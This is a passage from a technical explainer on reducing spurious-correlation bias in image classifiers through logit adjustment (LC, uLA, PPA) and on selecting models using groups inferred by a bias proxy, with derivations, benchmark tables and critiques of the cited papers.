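At $\eta = 2$ the push changes direction, and the network begins to treat water as evidence for a landbird. The ideal logits show the same thing:

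$$f_y(x) = \log p(x \mid y, z) + (1 - \eta)\log p(y \mid z) + \text{const}$$

Half of the correlation remains at $\eta = 0.5$, and all of it returns with the opposite sign at $\eta = 2$, so in theory the right value is 1. Menon and colleagues show that other values can also be correct if each example's loss is multiplied by a weight, which for a single background is $p(y \mid z)^{\eta - 1}$. At $\eta = 0$, this weighting is ordinary reweighting by inverse frequency. Tsirigotis and colleagues don't use these weights, and treat $\eta$ as a setting that can compensate for badly calibrated probabilities.

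In the real Waterbirds data, the margins differ between backgrounds:

| Background | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Margin for the rarer bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 3,498 | 56 | 4.13 |
| Water | 184 | 1,057 | 1.75 |

Waterbirds on land receive the larger margin because they are rarer among images with their background. The counts determine the size of the margin, whereas JTT's upweighting factor has to be found by trial and error.

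### Two guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that their loss is *Fisher consistent* with group-balanced accuracy. This means that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, minimising the loss also gives the highest possible group-balanced accuracy. They first find the best classifier. The accuracy on a group $(y,a)$ can be written as an average over all inputs, in which each input counts in proportion to $P(y,a \mid x)/P(y,a)$. Assigning an input $x$ to class $y$ therefore adds to group-balanced accuracy in proportion to the sum of these ratios over the attribute values, and the best prediction is

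$$\arg\max_y \sum_a \frac{P(y, a \mid x)}{P(y, a)}$$

If the input determines the attribute, only the term for the attribute's actual value $a_x$ remains, and the sum reduces to $P(y \mid a_x, x)/P(y, a_x)$. The logarithm of this ratio is an ordinary logit minus the log-prior, which is what the adjusted loss produces.

The condition can fail if the background is a muddy shore that could pass for land or water. Two terms then remain in the sum, and no single offset is correct. The proof also uses the true attribute and group frequencies. If a proxy supplies both and misclassifies a landbird on water as a landbird on land, the image receives the offset of a typical image, so its loss is small and it contributes almost no gradient.

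Tsirigotis and colleagues prove a different result for logit adjustment with true bias labels. They assume the model is well specified, meaning some setting of its weights reproduces $p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x, z)$ exactly. The network that minimises the loss then maximises a lower bound on group-balanced accuracy.

The bound is the accuracy of a classifier that has to name both the class and the bias attribute, averaged equally over groups. After training, the score for a pair $(y,z)$ factorises into

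$$e^{f_y(x)} \cdot C(z, x)$$

where $C$ does not depend on the class. The best class and the best attribute can therefore be chosen separately, and the class prediction is just the network's highest logit. Naming both correctly is never more likely than naming the class correctly, which gives the inequality.

The lower bound can be far below group-balanced accuracy. For example, if a classifier predicts the class correctly 90% of the time and the attribute correctly 60% of the time, independently, the bound is 54%. Raising the bound does not necessarily raise group-balanced accuracy. But if the input determines the attribute, the attribute is always predicted correctly, so the bound equals group-balanced accuracy and this result agrees with that of Liu and colleagues.

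Both results assume that a group looks the same in training and test data. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the corresponding assumption for rare classes is hard to meet, because a few training images don't cover the variety of new ones. Even when the group's frequency is known exactly, 56 training images of waterbirds on land may be too few for a network to learn what the group looks like.

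### Networks that fit every training example

Fisher consistency describes what happens with unlimited data. A large network trained on a finite dataset can classify every training image correctly and then keep lowering the loss by making all its logits larger. A fixed margin of 2.94 matters a great deal when logits differ by two or three, but much less when they differ by 20.

To see this in the two-class case, let $d$ be the lead of the correct logit and $m$ the margin. Once $d$ is large,

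$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,m - d}\right) \approx e^{m} \cdot e^{-d}$$

so the offset does nothing except multiply the example's loss by the constant $e^m$. In the example above, the constant is 19 for a landbird on water and 1/19 for a waterbird on water. Logit adjustment has become reweighting, so, like JTT's upweighting, it no longer moves the final boundary of a linear classifier on separable data.

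Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove this with a loss that contains three kinds of adjustment:

$$\omega_y \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_y} \cdot e^{-\Delta_y d}\right)$$

Here $\omega_y$ is a weight, $\iota_y$ an additive offset and $\Delta_y$ a factor that multiplies the logits. For a linear classifier on separable data, as the allowed size of the classifier's weights grows without limit, the boundary approaches one that depends only on the ratio of the two classes' $\Delta_y$ values, and $\omega_y$ and $\iota_y$ have no effect on it. If $\Delta_y$ is half as large for the rare class as for the common one, the closest examples of the rare class end up twice as far from the boundary as the closest examples of the common class.

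At the start of training, when all logits are zero, the gradient is proportional to the multiplicative factor $\Delta_y$, so a smaller factor for the rare class reduces that class's influence, whereas additive offsets increase it. Kini and colleagues therefore combine the two in the vector-scaling (VS) loss, using the offsets to speed up early training and the factors to shape the final boundary.

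They also trained networks on Waterbirds with the true groups and measured worst-group accuracy after the last of 300 epochs, without choosing an earlier checkpoint:

| Loss | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 68.1% |
| Additive offsets | 70.1% |
| Multiplicative factors | 75.4% |
| Both | 76.7% |
| Group DRO | 75.2% |

The two-point gain from additive offsets is within the spread between runs. This agrees with the theorem, but it tests the losses derived above only indirectly, because the offsets were an untuned power of the group size rather than the log-prior.

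Other experiments by Kini and colleagues are more favourable to additive offsets. On CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size, using a tuned multiple of the log-prior as the offset raised class-balanced accuracy from 71.9% to 80.8%, and adding multiplicative factors did not improve it further. The theorem's limit may therefore be far from where normal training ends. The theorem also assumes fixed features, whereas a deep network learns its features together with the classifier.

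Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about margins. They argue that LC corrects *geometric skew*, the tendency of ordinary training to give rare and common groups equal margins when the rare groups need larger ones. With LC, they measured much larger training margins for minority groups than for majority groups. They also trained a linear classifier on frozen features for Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% bias-conflicting images. Group-balanced accuracy was 20.8% with ordinary training, 23.8% with reweighting and 30.2% with LC. When they trained a whole network with true group labels, the figures were 39.5%, 42.1% and 54.3%.

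These results would conflict with the theorem only if the classifiers had reached the limit it describes, which seems unlikely in a finite training run. Together, the two papers suggest that additive adjustment helps while the logits remain moderate, and that its advantage over reweighting can fade once they grow larger.

The stopping time then partly determines how much debiasing the final network retains. A checkpoint from the middle of training may have large margins for the rare groups, while a later one may have drifted back towards the decision boundary that ordinary training would produce. Stronger weight decay can delay this drift by keeping the logits small. The derivation doesn't specify the stopping time or the weight decay, even when $\eta$ is fixed at 1, so choosing them still requires a good selection criterion, despite the loss's sound statistical basis.

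### Logit correction

LC trains two networks side by side. One is a bias proxy trained with generalised cross-entropy, and the other is the main network, whose logits the proxy corrects. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and update the proxy on it.
2. For each image, take the proxy's predicted class as the bias attribute $a_x$.
3. Update the estimated frequency of every pair of class and attribute.
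4. Add $\log \hat P(k, a_x)$ to the main network's logit for each class $k$, and update the main network with cross-entropy.

The proxy's output can stand for the attribute because Liu and colleagues assume that every class is tied to one attribute value of its own. If "waterbird" goes with water, the proxy's probability for "waterbird" serves as the probability of a water background. The frequency of a pair is then the average of these probabilities over the images of that class:

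$$\hat P(y, a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} P(a \mid x_i)$$

Computing this over the whole dataset after every update would be too slow, so LC keeps a moving average over batches that weights the old and new estimates equally. Liu and colleagues also tried updating the estimate once per epoch from all the data. This did much worse on Colored MNIST, probably because the proxy changes quickly at first and the estimate lags.

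LC's batches of 256 images are small for this purpose. If 0.5% of the images are bias-conflicting, a batch of coloured digits has on average 1.3 such images for 90 possible groups, so most of these groups will be absent from it. The estimates for the absent groups must then come largely from the small probabilities that the proxy assigns to other colours, so they depend on the proxy's calibration.

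The assumption that each class has its own attribute value seems to matter less. In one test, Liu and colleagues gave the digits 0 and 1 the same colour, and in another they gave the digit 0 two colours. Giving the method these colour assignments changed its accuracy by less than one point at every level of bias.

**Group MixUp** is LC's second component. It addresses the shortage of rare images, which no offset can make up for. For an image that the proxy misclassifies, such as a waterbird on land, it picks an image of the same class that the proxy classifies correctly, such as a waterbird on water. It then blends the two:

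$$x' = \lambda x_{\text{rare}} + (1 - \lambda)\, x_{\text{common}}, \qquad \lambda \text{ between } 0.5 \text{ and } 1$$

The rare image always makes up at least half of the blend, and the blend keeps the rare image's class label. LC blends the estimated frequencies in the same proportions. Blending lets each rare image appear in many variants, which makes it harder to memorise.

Liu and colleagues separated the two components on the BFFHQ portraits. The table gives accuracy on the bias-conflicting group:

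| | Without Group MixUp | With Group MixUp |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 56.87% | 63.22% |
| LC loss | 66.51% | 69.67% |

The loss alone adds 9.6 points, and Group MixUp adds another 3.2. LfF, which uses the same kind of proxy but reweights examples, reached 62.2%, about four points less than the loss alone.

The full method did well on the other benchmarks too. The next table gives worst-group accuracy, and includes DFA, a method that swaps features between images to create new combinations:

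| Method | Bias labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 62.9% | 46.9% |
| LfF | No | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| JTT | No | 85.8% | 81.5% |
| DFA | No | 87.7% | 84.1% |
| LC | No | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% |

LC comes within one percentage point of Group DRO on both datasets without using bias labels in training. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, LC's group-balanced accuracy is 71.3%, compared with 63.1% for Group DRO.

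However, LC relied on bias labels for selection, so these results are not label-free. Tsirigotis and colleagues list LC as using bias labels for selection in their comparison, and Liu and colleagues mark them as available for validation in their additional experiments. Selection can matter a good deal. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 84.2% to 90.7% across the six values Liu and colleagues tried for $q$ in the proxy's generalised cross-entropy, and the value they used, 0.8, was the best. They call the method quite robust to $q$, but this range of 6.5 points is larger than LC's lead over JTT.

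Tsirigotis and colleagues ran LC without bias labels on sMPI3D, their benchmark with missing combinations of shape and colour. They left out Group MixUp so that no method had extra data augmentation. The table gives group-balanced accuracy by the number of colours, out of six, that each shape had in training:

| Colours per shape | ERM | LC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.9% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 47.7% | 45.0% |
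| 4 | 71.9% | 61.7% |
| 5 | 83.1% | 94.6% |

LC was no better than ordinary training when two or more colours were missing, and ten points worse with four colours. With five colours, it was more than 11 points better, although according to the accompanying text it did not improve on the share of combinations seen in training, which is 83.3% in that case. The loss can therefore help with unseen combinations, but apparently only when most combinations are present in training.

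### Adjusting groups instead of classes

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (PPA) applies the log-prior to groups. The mistakes of its proxy, which works on CLIP features without the class directions, divide each class into two pseudo-groups. PPA then trains a second linear classifier on the full features to predict the pseudo-group $g$ instead of the class. With $\hat\beta_g$ for the share of pseudo-group $g$ and $h_g(x)$ for its logit, the loss is

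$$-\log \frac{e^{h_g(x) + \eta \log \hat\beta_g}}{\sum_{g'} e^{h_{g'}(x) + \eta \log \hat\beta_{g'}}}$$

PPA uses the logit adjustment loss of Menon and colleagues, with groups in place of classes. On Waterbirds, the classifier has four logits, two for each kind of bird. To predict a class, PPA adds the logits of its two groups. Because the classifier is linear, PPA can instead add the two groups' weights once after training and keep one set of weights per class.

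The paper presents this sum as the optimal rule for group-balanced accuracy, but its proof contains an error. Liu and colleagues derive the optimal rule, which adds the ratios $P(g \mid x)/P(g)$, and these ratios are exponentials of the adjusted logits. The paper's proof replaces each exponential with the logit itself, as if the two were proportional.

The difference can change a prediction. Suppose the two waterbird groups have adjusted logits of 3 and −3, and the two landbird groups have 1 and 1. The exponentials add up to 20.1 for "waterbird" and 5.4 for "landbird", so the optimal prediction is "waterbird". The logits add up to 0 for "waterbird" and 2 for "landbird", so PPA predicts "landbird". This could happen when an image clearly belongs to one group of its class and clearly doesn't belong to the other. PPA's sum is therefore an approximation, and its support comes from experiments.

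An ablation with a CLIP ResNet-50 shows what each part contributes to worst-group accuracy. On MetaShift, the bias attribute is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors:

| Projection in the proxy | Group logit adjustment | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| Yes | No | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| No | Yes | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
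| True groups | Yes | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

The adjustment helps most on Waterbirds, where it raises accuracy by almost 74 points even with the simpler proxy. On CelebA, a better proxy adds another 21 points, which suggests that the quality of the groups limits how well the loss works. With PPA's own proxy, results are within 2.5 points of those with the true groups.

The best adjustment strengths were 1.2 on Waterbirds, 1.0 on CelebA and 0.9 on MetaShift, all close to the theoretical value. Fixing $\eta = 1$ on all three lowered worst-group accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Average accuracy fell steadily as $\eta$ increased, so choosing the strength by average accuracy would favour weaker or no adjustment.

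PPA trains without bias labels but uses them for model selection. The researchers evaluated each network after every epoch and kept the checkpoint with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. They used the last checkpoint for BAR, a dataset of six human actions that are each tied to a typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, because it has no validation set. With the same ResNet-50, PPA reached 76.8% on BAR, compared with 54.9% for ordinary training and 58.5% for JTT. But CLIP reached 74.4% without any training on BAR, and PPA starts from that classifier, so much of PPA's lead may come from preserving what CLIP had learned.

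LC, uLA and PPA calculate their offsets from estimated frequencies. MARLA (2026) instead learns a low-rank correction to the logits, meaning one limited to a small number of independent directions. A learned correction need not equal the log-prior, so the Bayes' rule derivation alone does not show what such a model will predict.

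## Scoring candidate models on guessed groups

When bias labels are missing, researchers can score candidate models on groups defined by a bias proxy's predictions. The score is still a mean or a minimum of group accuracies. The less biased model scores higher only if the proxy puts enough of the bias-conflicting examples in the same group.

### uLA's criterion

Tsirigotis and colleagues score a candidate network $f$ in three steps:

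1. Divide the validation set into pseudo-groups, or cells, so that $S_{y,b}$ holds the images of class $y$ for which the proxy predicts $b$.
2. Compute the candidate's accuracy in each cell.
3. Take the mean of these accuracies, or the lowest one.

With $A_{y,b}(f)$ for the share of images in $S_{y,b}$ that the candidate classifies correctly, the two versions are

$$\text{mean score} = \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{y,b} A_{y,b}(f), \qquad \text{minimum score} = \min_{y,b} A_{y,b}(f)$$

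Tsirigotis and colleagues found that the minimum suits tasks with few classes, so they use it for Waterbirds and CelebA and use the mean for Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and sMPI3D. A likely reason is that the mean weights all $K^2$ cells equally. The proxy disagrees with the label in $K^2 - K$ of them, which is 90% with ten classes but only half with two. On Waterbirds, half of the mean score would therefore come from images that the proxy gets right, where a biased model does well.

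With many classes, the minimum is of little use for comparing candidates because the cells are too small. For example, if 1% of a 5,000-image validation set with ten classes is bias-conflicting, a perfect proxy would spread those 50 images over 90 cells. If each image had a cell to itself, a model that was right on 90% of such images would have a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right, so the minimum would be zero for almost every candidate. The mean would still differ between candidates, although one image alone in its cell would count as much as all of the about 495 images in a cell where proxy and label agree.

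At least 40 of the 90 cells would be empty, so their accuracy would be undefined. The paper gives no rule for this case. The obvious solution is to leave empty cells out. Counting them as zero instead would not change the ranking by mean accuracy, because every candidate scored with the same proxy has the same empty cells, but it would make every candidate's minimum accuracy zero.

### Models A and B again

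We can also test this criterion on the two models used earlier to show why average accuracy fails. The validation set has 950 bias-aligned and 50 bias-conflicting images. Model A correctly classifies 99% of the bias-aligned images and 40% of the bias-conflicting ones. Model B, which is less biased, correctly classifies 94% and 85%, respectively.

Say the proxy *flags* the images it misclassifies. For simplicity, assume that the flagged images of each kind divide evenly between the two classes, and that a model's accuracy within a true group is the same on flagged and unflagged images. Each model then has one accuracy for the flagged cells and one for the unflagged cells.

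A good proxy might flag 45 of the 50 bias-conflicting images and 30 bias-aligned ones. A's accuracy on the flagged images is then (45 × 0.40 + 30 × 0.99) / 75 = 63.6%. A poor proxy might flag only 5 bias-conflicting images and 45 bias-aligned ones. The table gives the scores for both:

| | Good proxy, model A | Good proxy, model B | Poor proxy, model A | Poor proxy, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
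| Flagged cells | 63.6% | 88.6% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Unflagged cells | 98.7% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 93.6% |
| Mean score | 81.1% | 91.3% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| Minimum score | 63.6% | 88.6% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

With the good proxy, both versions of the score select B. With the poor one, the mean selects A and the minimum gives a tie.

Let $r_1$ be the share of flagged images that are bias-conflicting, which is the proxy's precision, and $r_0$ the same share among unflagged images. With $\Delta_{\text{al}}$ for A's lead on bias-aligned images and $\Delta_{\text{con}}$ for B's lead on bias-conflicting ones, B has the higher mean score if

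$$r_1 + r_0 > \frac{2\,\Delta_{\text{al}}}{\Delta_{\text{al}} + \Delta_{\text{con}}} = \frac{2 \times 5}{5 + 45} = 20\%$$

The sum is 60.5% for the good proxy and 14.7% for the poor one. Precision matters far more than recall. If a proxy flagged five bias-conflicting images and nothing else, B would still score higher on average, although with so few images chance could easily reverse the order. Low precision narrows the gap even when recall is high. About a quarter of the waterbirds in JTT's error set on the Waterbirds training data were on land. If about a quarter of the flagged images in each class were bias-conflicting, B's lead in the mean score would be about two points.

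The table also shows that scores from different proxies are not comparable. B's mean score is two points higher with the poor proxy than with the good one, because a poor proxy brings the score closer to average accuracy. This is a weakness in uLA's search, which varies the proxy's training length and weight decay along with the main network's settings and scores each trial with that trial's own proxy. A trial with model A and the poor proxy would score 94.7%, higher than the 91.3% for a trial with model B and the good proxy. Scoring all the candidates with the same proxy would avoid this.

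### When flagged images are simply hard

Real proxies tend to misclassify images that are difficult for any network, such as a bird half hidden by branches. The bias-aligned images they flag are therefore not a random sample, and a candidate's accuracy within a true group depends on the flag.

Suppose a proxy flags 15 bias-conflicting and 45 bias-aligned images. Under the simplifying assumption, the mean scores are 90.5% for A and 92.7% for B. Now suppose the 45 bias-aligned images are hard, and A classifies 80% of them correctly but B only 60%, perhaps because A can use the background as an extra clue. If the models' overall accuracies on the true groups stay the same, the mean scores become 83.9% for A and 80.8% for B. The criterion now favours A, the biased model, even though the proxy flags the same number of images of each kind.

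This error is hard to notice without bias labels, because the flagged cells would also have low accuracy if the candidate relied on the bias.

### How closely the score follows test accuracy

Tsirigotis and colleagues tested their criterion on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting images. They ran two hyperparameter searches over the same range of settings. In one, the proxy was uLA's linear classifier on self-supervised features. In the other, they trained the entire proxy network on the class labels. For each trial, they compared the best validation score reached during training with the group-balanced test accuracy of the model that achieved that score.

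The correlation across trials was 0.819 with the self-supervised proxy (95% confidence interval 0.721 to 0.885) and 0.690 with the supervised one (0.588 to 0.770). Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation, which can make a supervised proxy's criterion little more than a measure of accuracy on the biased distribution, as with the poor proxy above.

The intervals overlap slightly. If they were computed with the usual Fisher transformation, their widths imply about 67 and 131 trials, and the correlations differ by about two standard errors. The self-supervised proxy's advantage is therefore plausible, but this comparison does not firmly establish it.

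A high correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice, since it can come largely from trials with a bad learning rate, which do poorly on any score. The order of the best few candidates matters more for selection, and Tsirigotis and colleagues report that with the self-supervised proxy the relationship stayed strong among high-scoring trials. In one training run they plot, their score followed group-balanced test accuracy more closely than ordinary validation accuracy did, and peaked near the best checkpoint. However, they give no correlation across trials for ordinary validation accuracy, so the study doesn't measure how much the cells add.

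### Other criteria

Several other methods change how researchers score candidates. Bardenhagen and colleagues were already using guessed groups for this in 2021, and Pezeshki and colleagues use the groups that XRM discovers. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) proposes EVaLS (environment-based validation and loss-based sampling). *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the true groups but refits part of each candidate before scoring it.

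| Method | Division of the validation set | Score | Bias labels for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| uLA | Class and proxy's predicted class | Mean or minimum | No |
| Bardenhagen and colleagues | Mistakes of early-stopped proxies | Minimum for each proxy, then the mean over proxies | No |
| XRM | Class and mistakes of either twin | Minimum | No |
| EVaLS | Class and inferred environment | Minimum | No |
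| ProME | True groups | Minimum, after refitting the last layer | Yes |

### Averaging over several proxies

Bardenhagen and colleagues train $M$ proxies for one epoch each, and mark the validation examples that each proxy misclassifies as its guess at the minority. If $\text{WGA}(f; b_m)$ is the candidate's worst-group accuracy on the groups guessed by proxy $b_m$, the criterion is

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{WGA}(f; b_m)$$

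An example that every proxy misclassifies belongs to the guessed minority in all $M$ terms, so it has more influence than one that a single proxy misclassifies by chance. Bardenhagen and colleagues compared one, two and four proxies on five datasets and found that using more proxies made the choice of stopping time more reliable. But averaging cannot remove mistakes that all the proxies share, and they are likely to share mistakes on hard bias-aligned images.

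This scheme fixes the proxies' settings before the search over the main model begins, so every candidate is scored on the same guessed groups and the scores are comparable. In scatter plots for CelebA and Colored MNIST, the criterion rose with true worst-group accuracy.

Bardenhagen and colleagues state in the abstract of their workshop paper, *Boosting Worst-Group Accuracy Without Group Annotations* (2021), that their procedure recovers the worst-group performance of methods that use true group labels. The figures that Tsirigotis and colleagues quote support this only for CelebA, where the procedure reached 78.9%, compared with 77.8% for ordinary training with models selected using bias labels. On Waterbirds it reached 78.5%, compared with 86.7% for the same baseline.

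### Selecting on XRM's groups

Pezeshki and colleagues use XRM's marks on the validation examples to compute worst-group accuracy. They train the final model with ten random combinations of settings and choose the combination and stopping point with the highest score. They then repeat the training with ten random seeds.

The next table gives worst-group test accuracy for Group DRO and ERM. "Classes" means that classes took the place of groups. The choice of groups affects model selection for both methods, but it affects training only for Group DRO.

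| Dataset | Group DRO, classes | Group DRO, human groups | Group DRO, XRM groups | ERM, classes | ERM, human groups | ERM, XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 54.3% | 55.1% | 58.6% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 67.9% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 64.7% |
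| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% | 64.2% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| ImageNetBG | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| ColorMNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 11.3% |

Group DRO did slightly better with XRM's groups than with human-annotated ones on Waterbirds and CelebA, and one to three points worse on MultiNLI, CivilComments and MetaShift. The average over all seven datasets is 78.1% with XRM's groups and 70.1% with human-annotated ones, but XRM's lead is entirely due to ColorMNIST. Without that dataset, the average is half a point higher with human-annotated groups.

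ColorMNIST is a special case because its human annotations give only the source of each digit, not its colour. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other, so balancing the two sources doesn't discourage a model from using colour. XRM separated out the digits with colours that were unusual for their label.

The ERM columns are the cleaner test of XRM's groups as a selection criterion, since the candidates are trained in the same way in all three. On average, selection by worst-class accuracy gave 58.3%, XRM's groups 60.1% and human groups 60.8%, so XRM's groups recovered most of the 2.5-point gain from human groups. The result was least stable on CivilComments, where the standard deviation across seeds was almost ten points. The selection criterion made no difference on Waterbirds, perhaps because every ERM candidate relied on the background to a similar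 extent. A stronger test, not included in these experiments, would train Group DRO on one set of groups and select with another.

XRM's groups also worked less well with other training methods. On Waterbirds, group reweighting reached 82.0% with XRM's groups and 87.3% with human ones, and group subsampling reached 77.7% and 87.1%. On CivilComments, subsampling reached 44.6% with XRM's groups, compared with 65.4% using classes alone.

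Guessed groups can still be useful when they don't match the human ones. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven types of subject, and researchers test on a style that was absent from training. With photographs held out, XRM's split roughly followed the styles for houses but put every dog into the same environment. Pezeshki and colleagues then trained models with CORAL, a method that aligns features across environments, and selected them by average accuracy over the validation environments. Accuracy on the worst held-out style was 77.3% with XRM's environments and 77.7% with human ones. Random environments gave 71.6%, slightly less than ordinary training.

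### Environment-based validation

EVaLS starts from a finished ERM network and changes only its last layer. Ghaznavi and colleagues divide the validation set at random into two parts and proceed as follows:

1. In the first part, select the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss from each class.
2. Retrain the last layer on these examples.
3. Divide the second part into two environments, and divide each of these by class.
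4. Repeat the retraining with different values of $k$ and other settings, and keep the model whose lowest accuracy over the resulting $2K$ subsets is highest.

High-loss examples come disproportionately from minority groups and low-loss examples from majority groups, so the right $k$ can give roughly balanced data. The theory shows that suitable cutoffs exist under certain conditions but doesn't give their values, so the method depends on its selection criterion.

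Ghaznavi and colleagues infer the environments with an earlier method, EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning). It looks for a way to split the data in two so that the best way to use the ERM network's predictions differs as much as possible between the parts. If the network relies on the background, its predictions should be reliable in one part and misleading in the other.

They measure the quality of the split by its *group shift*, the difference between the minority group's shares in the two environments of a class, or $|r_1 - r_0|$ in the notation used for models A and B. In that example, the good proxy has a group shift of 59 points and the poor one has 5. EIIL averaged 28.7 points on the datasets with spurious correlations, which would be enough to favour B.

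To isolate the effect of selection, Ghaznavi and colleagues also ran EVaLS-GL, which trains the same way but selects models using true group labels. UrbanCars, the third dataset in this comparison, has a second spurious attribute that the group labels don't cover.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVaLS, inferred environments | 88.4 ± 3.1% | 85.3 ± 0.4% | 82.1 ± 0.9% |
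| EVaLS-GL, true groups | 89.4 ± 0.3% | 84.6 ± 1.6% | 83.5 ± 1.7% |

Replacing the true groups with guessed ones lowered the result by at most 1.4 points, and on CelebA the result was slightly better with guessed groups. This is stronger evidence for selection on guessed groups than most comparisons between methods, because both rows use the same training procedure. But each row averages only three runs, and the larger spread on Waterbirds suggests that selection picked a noticeably worse model in some of them. The balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set also help selection.

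When two environments have nearly the same mix of groups, they add no information about the groups beyond the class labels, so the score is close to worst-class accuracy. The group shift was only 0.8 points in the minority class of CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points in two classes of MultiNLI. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore don't apply EVaLS to these datasets. They suggest that the attributes there don't predict the label well enough to be detectable in the network's final layers. Measuring the group shift requires true group labels, so a user without them could not check for this problem directly.

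Selecting models with guessed groups can even work better than selecting them with true groups if the labels leave out one of the biases. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset in which each image places a CIFAR-10 photograph above a red or green picture of a digit or an item of clothing. The photograph determines the class, and the colour and type of the lower picture are both spuriously correlated with the class. They supplied labels for the type but not for the colour, then measured accuracy on the worst group defined by both. EVaLS did better than EVaLS-GL, which selected models using the type labels.

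### Scoring a model after repair

Refitting the last layer, as in DFR, can turn a network with low worst-group accuracy into a strong model. In ProME, published in August 2026, Wang and colleagues therefore argue that researchers who plan to refit the layer should rank checkpoints by their accuracy after refitting.

They save checkpoints $\theta_t$ at fixed points in training, along with the one that has the highest worst-group validation accuracy before any refitting. They then apply DFR to each network, fitting a new last layer $h_t$ on the validation set. The final choice is

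$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \text{WGA}_{\text{val}}(h_t \circ \theta_t)$$

where $h_t \circ \theta_t$ is the network with its new last layer. ProME trains the network without bias labels, but it uses them to fit the new layers as well as to compare the results, so neither selection nor the complete method is label-free.

Wang and colleagues report worst-group accuracies for ProME of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, averaging 87.0%. The best earlier method in their table with the same access to labels averages 83.9%. XRM with Group DRO, which needs no bias labels for training or selection, averages 83.1% and comes within 0.2 points of ProME on CelebA. The earlier results come from their original papers, so differences in protocol may explain part of the gap.

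Their experiments on Waterbirds show how much refitting changes the comparison. The four variants differ in how they divide the training data and whether they penalise differences between the parts:

| Variant | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Margin from the current network | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Loss from the current network | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Margin, no penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |
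| Margin from a separate, frozen network | 69.0% | 90.6% |

Refitting shrinks the range from 12.20 points to 1.25. It also changes the order, and the variant that uses ProME's own margins comes last, although the remaining differences are within the spread between runs. A score computed before refitting would therefore exaggerate the differences between the finished models, but choosing among them matters little if they are all almost equally good.

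The choice had a larger effect on CelebA. Refitting a single saved checkpoint gave 86.94%, while choosing from checkpoints saved at fixed points gave 89.31%. A randomly chosen pool did slightly better, at 89.87%, so the gain seems to come from having several candidates rather than the schedule.

Wang and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation to set the regularisation strength, but then refit each layer on the full validation set and rank the results on that same set. Waterbirds has fewer validation images than features, so the ranking may partly reward overfitting unless the regularisation is strong enough. Setting aside some labelled images for the final comparison would avoid this.

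The environments that ProME uses in training could not simply replace the bias labels in its ranking. ProME splits the data at the median margin, where an image's margin is its similarity to the average features of its own class minus its similarity to those of the other class. The two halves are equal in size, so the mean of a model's accuracies on them is its average accuracy. Using the lower of the two accuracies is only a little better, because if 5% of the images are bias-conflicting, they can make up at most 10% of the low-margin half, the share at which models A and B tie.

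## Using one bias proxy for both training and selection

uLA, the method of Tsirigotis and colleagues, uses the same bias proxy in two places. The proxy determines the offsets in the logit adjustment loss that trains the main network, and it defines the pseudo-groups on which uLA compares settings and checkpoints. Training and selection are therefore both label-free. But they also depend on the same guess, so a mistake by the proxy can leave the main network biased and also keep that bias out of the score.

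### The complete procedure

uLA needs class labels for a training set and a validation set, and a pretrained network. For one combination of settings, it works as follows:

1. Freeze the pretrained network and train a linear classifier on its features to predict the class. Together they form the proxy, which does not change after this step.
2. Apply the proxy to every training image. Divide its logits by the temperature $\tau$ and turn them into probabilities $p_\tau(b \mid x)$, where $b$ is a class that the proxy could predict.
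3. Estimate how often each true class $y$ occurs with each $b$:

$$\hat P(y, b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} p_\tau(b \mid x_i), \qquad \hat P(y \mid b) = \frac{\hat P(y, b)}{\sum_k \hat P(k, b)}$$

4. Build the main network from a copy of the pretrained network and a new linear layer with random weights. Train all its weights with the loss

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(f_y(x) + \eta \log \hat P(y \mid \hat b(x))\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(f_k(x) + \eta \log \hat P(k \mid \hat b(x))\big)}$$

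5. After every epoch, compute the main network's accuracy on each pseudo-group of the validation set. The score is the mean or the minimum of these accuracies.
6. Keep the checkpoint with the highest score.

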